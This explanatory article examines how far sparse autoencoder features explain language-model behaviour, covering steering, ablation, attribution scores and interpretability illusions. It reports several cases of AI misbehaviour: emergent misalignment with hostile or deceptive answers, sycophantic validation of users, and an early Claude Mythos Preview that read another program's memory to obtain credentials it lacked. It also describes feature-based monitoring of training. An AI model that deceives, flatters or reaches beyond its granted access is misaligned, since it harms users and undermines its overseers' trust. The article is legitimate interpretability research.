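# Limits of sparse autoencoder features as explanations of model behaviour

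## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what it is meant to explain

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts drawn from a large learned set. These parts are called features, and many of them activate on text that a person can describe in a phrase, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network performs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of SAEs, most from the previous three years.

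A language model's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, and nobody can tell from its billions of weights why it refused one request or flattered one user. If the model's internal activity can be broken into named parts, called features, a researcher can look up which ones were active at the time and offer them as the reason. Researchers disagree about how much this explains, because they disagree about what a feature is and what experiments on it can establish.

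### The residual stream and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Almost all current models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. The layers are connected by the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel. At each token, the stream starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

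There is little reason to expect an individual coordinate of this vector to represent anything in particular, because one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

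Superposition is the usual explanation for how a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions: it gives the concepts directions that partly overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, which arranged their concepts in triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The paper described it as very unclear how much would carry over to real models.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a triangle to show how three concepts can share two dimensions. Each concept is represented by an arrow of length 1 in a plane, with the arrows at 120 degrees to one another, so the inner product of any two is −½. If one concept is present at strength 1, taking the inner product with each arrow gives readings of 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, and the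 recovery is exact. If two concepts are present at strength 1, each reads as only ½. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the result is zero, just as it would be with no concept present. The sharing therefore works if the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and they rarely occur together.

Superposition would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons poor units of explanation. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, superposition also rules out older tools such as principal component analysis, which cannot return more directions than there are dimensions. Researchers therefore study directions instead of single neurons, and look for more directions than the space has dimensions.

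The search rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that the activity vector is roughly a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak form, on which some concepts work this way, from a strong form, on which all do. The weak form has a good deal of support, but experiments have shown that the strong form is false for some models. Some concepts have a more complicated geometry than a single line, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also points out, but a standard SAE still looks for single lines.

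### How an SAE splits up an activation vector

Let h be the residual-stream vector at one token. The first layer of the SAE, the encoder, turns h into a list of feature activations:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild h from that list:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z is much longer than h, and most of its entries are zero for any given token. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, the number z_i is how strongly feature i fires, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Whatever the decoder fails to rebuild, e = h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts the weights over a very large sample of activation vectors to minimise

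‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The first term measures the SAE's error in reconstructing the vector. The second grows with the total activation, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Without a sparsity constraint, an SAE with more features than dimensions could learn to copy its input and would reveal nothing. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold below which a feature counts as off.

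Neither term in the training objective measures meaning or what the model goes on to do with h. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), who trained some of the best-known SAEs, call their objective only a proxy for interpretability. Researchers discovered after training SAEs that many of the features can be named.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the stream has three dimensions and the dictionary holds four features, with invented labels: French text, direction (1, 0, 0); legal language, (0, 1, 0); cooking, (−0.6, −0.8, 0); and sport, (0, −0.6, 0.8). The encoder reads along the same four directions and subtracts 0.5 from each reading, and b_dec is zero. Now the vector h = (3, 2, 0.4) arrives. The readings are 3, 2, −3.4 and −0.88. After the subtraction and the ReLU, z = (2.5, 1.5, 0, 0), and so

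(3, 2, 0.4) = 2.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, 0.4)

The SAE's two active features represent the token as French legal text, but they don't fully reconstruct h. The error has a squared length of 0.66, about 5 per cent of h's 13.16. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.66 + 0.40 = 1.06. Part of the error lies along the two active directions because the SAE's activations for both features are too low. Real SAEs trained with this penalty have the same fault, which researchers call shrinkage. Another part of the error, the 0.4 on the third axis, belongs to neither active feature.

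Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the layer's activity. The rest, up to about a third, remained in the reconstruction error, which is not necessarily just noise.

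### How a feature gets its label

Training gives each feature an index number and a direction, but no name. To name a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE and collect the passages that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20 for each feature and looked for what the passages had in common. Feature 31,164,353 of their largest dictionary activated most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly on similar bridges and nearby tourist sights.

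The first guess at what a feature represents often needs revision. One feature fired on a misspelt variable name in a Python program, which suggested that it detected typos. It also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on typos in English prose. It fired on division by zero and invalid function inputs too, so the researchers labelled it "code error".

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so a language model usually does it. The model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description to serve as the label. A model then uses that description to predict how strongly the feature will activate on passages that weren't used to write it, and the label is scored on how well the predictions match the actual activations. By this measure, 100 randomly chosen features from Claude 3 Sonnet were significantly more interpretable than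 100 randomly chosen neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, also graded about 1,000 activations for each of a few features with simple labels, and found that strong activations fit the label very well and weak ones less well.

That grading measures specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the feature fires. Sensitivity is how often the feature fires when the concept is present, and Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure. A feature can score well on specificity and still miss many cases of the concept in its label.

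Labels made from top passages are also correlational, and they depend on which text someone searched. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google, in which people gave very different meanings to the same direction when they saw examples from different datasets. They add that people can often find a plausible interpretation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis to test on near misses as well as clear cases. They also distinguish between descriptions of what activates a feature and descriptions of what it contributes to the output, and top passages provide only the first kind.

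### Ablation, steering and the error term

To learn what a feature does, researchers change it partway through the model's computation and observe the output. In an ablation, they set the feature's activation to zero, or to a reference value such as its average, and run the later layers on the altered vector. In steering, they add a multiple of the feature's direction to the vector, often by clamping, which means holding the activation at a chosen value throughout the text.

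Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. When they clamped the code-error feature high on a program without bugs, the model produced an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model gave the output that the correct program would have produced. Interesting effects typically required values outside the range the feature reaches on ordinary text, and values around 100 times the maximum usually made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Steering experiments therefore tend to put a model into states that it would seldom or never enter by itself.

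Both procedures have to deal with the reconstruction error. The obvious way to edit a feature is to change z to z′, decode it, and pass the result to the next layer. But this also throws e away, and the loss of e can do a lot of damage. In one test that Sharkey and colleagues report, researchers replaced activity in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. The model's predictions fell to the level of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The usual practice is therefore to add the error back after the edit:

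h′ = W_dec z′ + b_dec + e = h + W_dec (z′ − z)

In the toy case, ablating the legal-language feature this way changes (3, 2, 0.4) to (3, 0.5, 0.4), so only the second coordinate moves. If the researcher had dropped the error, the result would have been (2.5, 0, 0). All three coordinates would have changed, with no way to tell which change affected the output. However, keeping the error leaves 0.5 along the legal direction, because that part of the signal was in the error, which the ablation doesn't touch. Lamsiyah and colleagues also caution that adding the error back does not ensure that h′ is a vector the model could reach naturally.

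Ablating features one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each, so researchers often estimate the effect instead. A feature's attribution is its activation multiplied by the inner product of its direction with the gradient of the output with respect to h. This linearly approximates the effect of ablating the feature.

### Emergent misalignment and distribution shift

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after someone fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on a narrow set of bad examples. In the standard case, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code then gives hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers have linked the change to features that seem to represent personas, so emergent misalignment is a natural test of what a feature can explain.

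Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to build or test a tool and the inputs people later use it on. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained on neither images nor text in the model's chat format, yet many of their features responded sensibly to both. But according to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lack the good features for refusing harmful requests that SAEs trained on chat data have.

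### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a model flatters its users. A researcher finds a feature labelled "sycophantic praise" and writes that this feature explains the flattery. The sentence could mean any of the following:

1. The feature fires when the model flatters.
2. Changing the feature changes how much the model flatters.
3. The model cannot flatter without the feature.
4. The feature shows how the flattery came about.

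Each needs its own evidence. Shi and colleagues draw similar distinctions on a six-level scale, from a concept being detectable in the activity to an account that correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. They stress that one level does not necessarily imply the next.

Recording activations is enough to show that a feature fires along with a behaviour, but it is a poor guide to how much the feature matters for the output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which the model completes with "Sacramento". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose ablation affected the answer most. The California feature was one of the most important but ranked 97th by activation. Across this prompt and one other, activation had a correlation of 0.12 with ablation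 effect, while attribution had a correlation of 0.81 with it.

Showing that a feature controls a behaviour requires an intervention. A successful intervention is causal evidence about the intervention's effect, but it may be little evidence of what the model does without it. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a three-number example, built on an earlier argument by Makelov and others. A model represents each input as a vector of three numbers and outputs the sum of the second and third. Input A produces the vector (2, 0, 1) and the output 1, while input B produces (0, 0, 0) and the output 0. The first coordinate also differs between the inputs, but it doesn't affect the output, so the third coordinate causes the whole difference. Suppose a researcher copies A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, into B. B's vector becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes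 1, so the direction appears to be the cause. But the edit worked by using A's first coordinate, which has no effect on the output, to change B's second coordinate, which is zero for both inputs, and it left the third coordinate unchanged.

Ablation can test whether the behaviour needs the feature, but a negative result is hard to interpret. If the flattery survives, the feature may be irrelevant, or the model may have a second route to the same output. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that such redundancy can make a feature the model does use look dispensable. If the flattery stops, the result covers only the prompts tested and the value that replaced the feature, so other prompts could still bring the flattery back.

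"How the behaviour came about" can refer to a single run of the model, in which earlier components activated the feature and later ones used it, or to training, in which particular data and updates led the model to flatter. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, and by itself it doesn't identify those components or that training history. Sharkey and colleagues make the related criticism that SAEs decompose the activations passing through a network's mechanisms, so the mechanisms themselves, which lie largely in the weights, still need to be analysed.

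Any of the four claims may also hold only for the prompts a researcher tried. A feature that fires alongside flattery in product reviews might not fire when the model flatters a programmer, and an ablation that removes flattery from single answers might have no effect in a long conversation. Each claim therefore needs its own test on new inputs.

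## Why a feature that accompanies a behaviour may not cause it

A dictionary can hold millions of features, too many to ablate one by one. Researchers therefore rank them by a score that takes less compute and run experiments only on the highest-ranked ones. Many of these scores measure how closely a feature goes along with a behaviour, which can mislead, as it did with the Kobe Bryant prompt.

Anthropic ran into this problem while monitoring the training of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), researchers flagged transcripts in which features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour fired unusually strongly. They then had to discard groups of transcripts in which the features matched their labels but the model was only reading about the concept, or writing fiction in which a character brought it up.

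### Five scores and what they measure

Some of the scores involve a probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true. A feature is aligned with the probe if its direction has a large inner product with the probe's weight vector w.

| Score | How researchers compute it | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | Average activation on text with the behaviour, minus the average on text without it | The feature fires more when the behaviour is present |
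| Probe alignment | Inner product of the feature's direction with w | The probe's reading would change if the feature fired |
| Gradient | Inner product of the feature's direction with the gradient of the output | A small push along the direction would change the output |
| Attribution | The gradient score times the feature's distance from a reference value | By a linear estimate, removing the feature would change the output |
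| Ablation effect | Run the model again without the feature | Removing the feature did change the output on these prompts |

Only the ablation effect is measured by changing the model's activity. Activation difference does not reflect what the later layers do, so a feature for apologies could rank first for refusals because the model apologises when it refuses. Probe alignment does not reflect the later layers either, or whether the feature ever fires. The gradient depends on the later layers, but it can be large for a feature that is inactive on the prompt.

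### OpenAI's attribution score

At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used a score that approximates the ablation effect at a fraction of the cost. They start from a prompt and a completion C that shows the behaviour of interest. Let a be the model's activation vector at one token of the prompt, ā the average of such vectors over many prompts, and d the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Let L be the model's loss on C, which rises as C becomes less probable. The feature helped to produce C if replacing its component a·d with the average value ā·d would raise the loss:

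ΔL = L(with a·d replaced by ā·d) − L(as it was)

OpenAI's dictionaries typically have 2 million features, so computing this exactly for each one would cost too much. The gradient g of L with respect to a, on the other hand, takes one backward pass and serves for all of them. Along the direction d, the loss has slope g·d. The replacement moves the component by ā·d − a·d, which equals −(a − ā)·d. To first order, the change in a function is its slope times the distance moved, so

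ΔL ≈ −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

The right-hand side is the attribution score. It is positive when increasing the feature's activation makes C more probable (g·d is negative) and the activation is above its average.

Suppose g·d = −0.2 and the component is 3 above average, so the score is 0.6. If L is the negative natural logarithm of C's probability, removing the feature should cut that probability to about 55 per cent of its original value, since e^−0.6 ≈ 0.55. A feature that is 10 above average but has a gradient of zero scores 0, although it would rank far ahead of the first feature by activation. A feature with a steep gradient that is exactly at its average also scores 0. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe the gradient as a way to find features that could produce a completion, and attribution as a way to find those that did. They therefore prefer to compute attribution on completions that the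 model itself wrote.

To narrow the score to one behaviour, they have the model write a second completion, C′, without that behaviour. They subtract the score for C′ from the score for C, then average over the tokens of the prompt and over many such pairs. Both completions follow the same prompt, so a is identical for both, and only the gradients differ. A high result therefore means that the model's state before answering favoured the bad answer along the direction d, not that the feature was more active before the bad answer than before the good one. The formula also uses the component a·d in place of the SAE's own activation. Feature directions overlap, so this component can be high even when the SAE's activation for the feature is zero.

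The approximation works only if the slope stays about the same from a·d to ā·d. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that it fails, for example, on the plateau of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1. At an input of 6, the sigmoid is 0.998 and its slope is 0.0025, so the linear estimate for moving the input to 0 is a drop of 0.015. The true drop is 0.498. A score near zero can therefore mean either that a feature is irrelevant or that its effect has levelled off. Integrated gradients, a refinement that averages the slope over the whole path, would give the right answer here but needs more computation.

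### One feature behind two behaviours

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the score on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and they used 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions from it. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they used 148 pairs from it. For each model, they took the 100 features with the highest attribution difference. For comparison, they also took the 100 features whose activation differed most between that model and a separate well-behaved one, the method OpenAI had previously used to search for the causes of emergent misalignment. They then steered with every feature on both lists, subtracting it from the misbehaving model and adding it to the well-behaved one, and GPT-5 graded the results.

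In both cases the attribution list had more features that could reduce or induce the behaviour, and the average effect was larger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing say this is unsurprising, since only attribution accounts for a feature's effect on the output. But they tested the features by steering, so the comparison establishes that attribution is better at finding features that can change the behaviour, not that those features were responsible for the original completions. Ablating them in the misbehaving models would have tested that more directly.

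The same feature had the highest attribution in both cases. Of the features on either list, it also induced each behaviour most strongly in a well-behaved model, increasing misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. It activates most on long, emotionally charged political arguments. Steering with it produces aggressive and incendiary writing, and the researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

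It is unclear what this feature explains about either behaviour. The provocative feature accompanies both, so it can't explain why one model gave hostile answers and the other endorsed a user's mistaken belief. That difference must come from the prompts, the rest of the models' activity, or their training. The feature might account for something the behaviours have in common. The words it promotes include "outrage" and "unacceptable" but also "embrace" and "utterly", which would fit a general push towards extreme statements that produces hostility in one setting and excessive agreement in another. A more mundane possibility is that any strong push towards over-the-top text breaks down a well-behaved model's restraint, in which case the 53 and 40 per cent figures reflect the push and not the two models. One could test these explanations by removing the feature from each misbehaving model and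 measuring how much of each behaviour remains. Dupre la Tour and Mossing say only that the overlap deserves more attention.

### Features that a truth probe picks out

Probes raise a similar problem. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features most aligned with a truth probe drive a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, factual statements and instructed it to respond deceptively, answering "True" or "False". Their probe, taken from earlier work, distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

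Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways, by alignment with the probe and by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 16 of the two rankings had only 2 features in common, and the top 200 had 22. That is far more than chance would produce (0.02 and 2.4), but still a small minority. They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how many of the model's answers flipped:

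| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's reading three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. It also removed more of the residual stream (13.9 per cent of its length, against 5.7 per cent), so the size of the edit doesn't explain the result. The gradient ranking did poorly, which fits the logic of the attribution score, because a feature with a steep gradient has little effect if it is hardly active.

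The findings are narrower than the paper's title suggests. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the entire probe direction, 18.1 per cent of the answers flipped, so the information that the probe decodes does affect the model's output. The failure was in ranking features by alignment alone, and adding activation to the ranking corrected much of it. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between features high in both rankings and features that only the probe favoured also shrank, to 12.2 per cent against 8.5 per cent.

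The effective features seem to push the model towards "True" whether or not it is correct, so they don't amount to a mechanism for lying. In a test on 800 statements, removing the 16 features high in both rankings turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The features' effects also don't simply add up. Removing 96 such features flipped 31 per cent of answers, but removing all 126 flipped only 10 per cent, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed in the opposite direction. These results come from one model, one layer and one task.

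### Why observation alone cannot settle the matter

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a general reason for such failures. Suppose two coordinates of a model's activity always have the same value, and the output copies the second. On ordinary prompts, the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but steering along it alone does not change the output. More prompts would not help, because the two coordinates are equal on all of them. Guo and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of models, scores based only on observed activations and outputs cannot determine the effect of an edit that moves activations outside the range of variation in the data, or even whether that effect is positive or negative. A researcher who has the model's weights can avoid this problem by computing gradients.

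One study tested how well a feature's correlation with a model's output predicts its causal effect, using four pairs of models and SAEs, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For each feature, it fitted a linear probe to the model's output and used the slope to predict the result of an intervention. For features selected by a statistical test of importance, the true local effect of steering was typically only 3 to 5 per cent of what the slope implied. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient estimate predicted the sign of that effect correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, while the probe did so in only 17 to 35 per cent.

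The probe's figures are below 50 per cent partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe used only the last token of the prompt, and many features were active only at earlier tokens, so it often predicted no effect. Probes that covered more of the prompt avoided most of these zero predictions but still overstated the effects.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that the importance test ranked first barely changes this probability, although it is an edit four times larger than removing the feature ranked 23rd. Removing the 23rd raises the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the correct answer. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the gap between a feature's importance ranking and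 its effect on the output but is not further evidence for it.

Attribution is also reliable only over a limited range of steering strengths. When each feature was steered by as much as its highest observed activation, attribution still predicted the direction of the effect almost every time. At five times that strength, the actual effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most features.

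A smaller experiment suggests that selectivity, or how exclusively a feature responds to one thing, is also a poor guide to causal importance, though researchers often find it persuasive. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a 1,024-feature SAE on GPT-2 Small as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears once. A feature for the name "Sid" fired 321 times more strongly when Sid was the right answer than when he was the repeated name, and a feature for "Jane" only 19 times more strongly. But removing the Jane feature reduced the model's preference for the right name more than three times as much as removing the Sid feature did. Across ten features, selectivity and the effect of removal had a correlation of −0.56. With so few features, a correlation that strong would arise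 by chance about one time in eleven, so the result is better evidence that selectivity fails to predict importance than that more selective features matter less. With 15 of the name features removed together, the model was still right on 98 per cent of prompts.

### "Reasoning" features that respond to wording

Some features fire much more on text in which a model works through a problem than on ordinary text, and several research groups have described them as reasoning features. Such text also has a distinctive style, with phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down". *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the features respond to the reasoning or to the style.

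Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to pick up stylistic cues. Suppose a cue word contributes a component of length 1 along a single direction, while the reasoning contributes a component of the same length spread over 100 directions, at about 0.1 each. A sparsity penalty effectively subtracts a fixed amount from every activation and sets any negative result to zero. If that amount is 0.3, the cue survives at 0.7 and nearly all of the reasoning disappears, even though the dictionary contains every direction needed to represent it. They present this as a simplified model that motivates their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

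Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. For each feature, they then took a few of the words that activate it most strongly and inserted them into ordinary text. Counting small effects, this measurably raised the activation of 45 to 90 of the 100 features, depending on the combination. In the 14 combinations for which the paper's main results give a breakdown, 23 to 66 features showed a large effect.

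The next test covered 248 features whose activation the inserted words had not changed. For each feature, Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what it detected and wrote possible counterexamples, in up to ten rounds. Some were passages that fit the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine. These counted as counterexamples if the feature's activation rose above half of its maximum on the original reasoning text. Others were paraphrases of reasoning that kept the logic but changed the wording, and these counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 features was classified as a genuine reasoning feature.

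This is strong evidence against labels such as "fires on reasoning". It is weaker evidence that the features have nothing to do with reasoning, because a persistent search could also find counterexamples for a feature that tracked reasoning fairly well on most text. The word-insertion test is causal, but it shows what makes the feature fire, not how the feature affects the output. Ma and colleagues also accept that reasoning may be spread over many features, with no single feature tracking it.

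Ma and colleagues checked the effect on output in a small steering test with three features. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent. They describe the results as minimal changes or degradations, although two of these falls are large. The features clearly can affect the model's answers, but a strong push along many other directions might also damage performance, so the falls don't show that the features carry out any reasoning.

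### What successful steering establishes

A model uses a direction to produce a behaviour only if activity along the direction varies when the model runs normally and later layers respond to that variation. Steering tests only whether later layers respond, at a strength the researcher chooses. If adding a direction makes a polite model hostile, later layers can produce hostility in response to that direction. But the model may not use that direction when it becomes hostile without steering.

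A feature's effect can also depend on how strongly it is activated. In a transcript from an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model lacked the credentials it needed for a task and looked for them in another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired at several points and peaked when the model proposed using low-level tools to read that memory. These activations alone do not show that the feature was driving the search.

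Anthropic steered the feature in both directions, and both reduced the model's search for credentials. Under negative steering, the model didn't consider looking in the memory and attempted the task by ordinary means. Under positive steering, it flagged the task as unsafe and refused. A researcher who had tried only negative steering would have concluded that the feature promotes the behaviour, while one who had tried only positive steering would have concluded that it prevents it. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, but stronger amplification suppressed it by causing refusals. These effects all occurred at steering strengths well below those that make the model's output incoherent.

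Anthropic interprets such features as representing both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad, so that a small amount of the feature evokes the action while a large amount triggers a refusal. The evidence for this is modest. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all negative, such as "hateful" and "disgusted", but even the closest three have a cosine similarity of only 0.13, on a scale where 1 means identical. Whatever the right interpretation, a single steering result cannot establish the feature's overall effect. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, so a result from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

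### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

Researchers have argued since 2023 about interventions that work through a mechanism the model does not normally use. The argument began with activation patching, which copies part of the model's activity from one run into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that copying a single direction can change the output as intended but still mislead researchers about how the model works.

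The three-number example in the previous section comes from their simplest case, a network that outputs its input unchanged. The network turns the input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output with the weights (0, 2, 1). The signal travels through the third value. The first is disconnected from the output because its weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output but is always zero. As before, a patch along the direction (1, 1, 0) uses the first value to switch on the second. If a researcher copies the component along this direction from a run with the input 5 into a run with the input 1, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had copied the third value.

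Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using a task in which the model completes sentences with the right name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in the desired way, on an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, measured as a difference in logits (the scores a model gives to possible next tokens). The reduction fell to 13.5 per cent when they first removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. Patching the whole layer increased the preference by 8 per cent. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

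A direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Patching along it reduced the preference by 141 per cent, which means the preference reversed on average. The reduction was still 128 per cent after removing the disconnected part of the direction, which the relevant attention heads ignore. Patching the entire stream gave a reduction of 124 per cent. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject patching, but recommend checking that an effect survives without the disconnected part.

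Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". The group, which includes the developers of DAS, regards such directions as simply facts about how networks represent information. They also argued that the check is faulty, because the obviously correct direction in the copying network fails it. The third value's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

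That figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 again. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 when treated this way, because the output weights in this network respond to only one direction, and removing the part they ignore always leaves that direction. The check therefore cannot be used to distinguish good directions from bad ones in the copying network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves noted that the distinction is artificial there, and they base their argument on real models.

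Wu and colleagues pointed out that the MLP patch changed the real model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, and they read this as a failure to find any structure. The preference can fall by a large fraction without changing the answer. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the preference is gone, but the model still gives the right name. The original paper had already argued that models often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues had a stronger objection to a further experiment on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and a direction trained that way may only return one memorised answer.

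The two groups agree almost entirely on the measurements. Wu and colleagues reran the name experiment and got nearly the same numbers, with a strong direction in the residual stream and almost nothing in the MLP layer. The groups disagree about what to call a pathway that works when someone activates it but is otherwise inactive. Such a pathway is a real property of the network, but it is a poor explanation of any output the model produced while the pathway was inactive.

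This problem is less likely to affect SAE features than directions found by DAS. An SAE learns its directions by reconstructing activity, without regard to their effect on the output, and most SAEs work on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think the illusion is less likely. But a researcher who steers with hundreds of features and reports the one with the largest effect is also searching for an effect, and may choose a feature that the model doesn't normally use.

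Later work focuses less on "illusions" and more on how far an edit takes the model from its normal states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods, including SAE reconstruction, produce vectors that differ from natural vectors more than natural vectors differ from each other. Even swapping values between natural vectors can produce an unnatural one. For example, if the natural vectors fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one point on the edge with the second coordinate of another can give a vector about 1.4r from the centre.

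Grant and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2024 reply, don't conclude that the methods are invalid. A departure is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but harmful if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to produce the expected output, or if it changes behaviour on untested inputs. They judge the harm by what the researcher wants to conclude, because the same edit can be acceptable for one claim and not for another. As a first remedy, they added a training term to DAS that penalises unnatural vectors. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this kept the patched activity closer to its natural range, and the patches worked just as well.

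## Why a feature that controls a behaviour may not explain its origin

An edit that keeps a model's activity within its normal range and changes a behaviour as intended may not reveal why the model learned that behaviour. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). If a neuron fires when a model is about to produce French, and raising its activation makes the model produce more French, a researcher has learned something about how the model produces French, but not why it works that way. Saphra thinks that predicting a model's future behaviour also requires knowing why.

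Emergent misalignment is a good case for separating what controls a behaviour from where it came from, because researchers know which training data caused it and can compare a model's features before and after training on that data. If training on wrong answers about car maintenance leads a model to recommend crimes, the harder problem is explaining why the training affected more than its advice about cars.

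### The toxic persona feature

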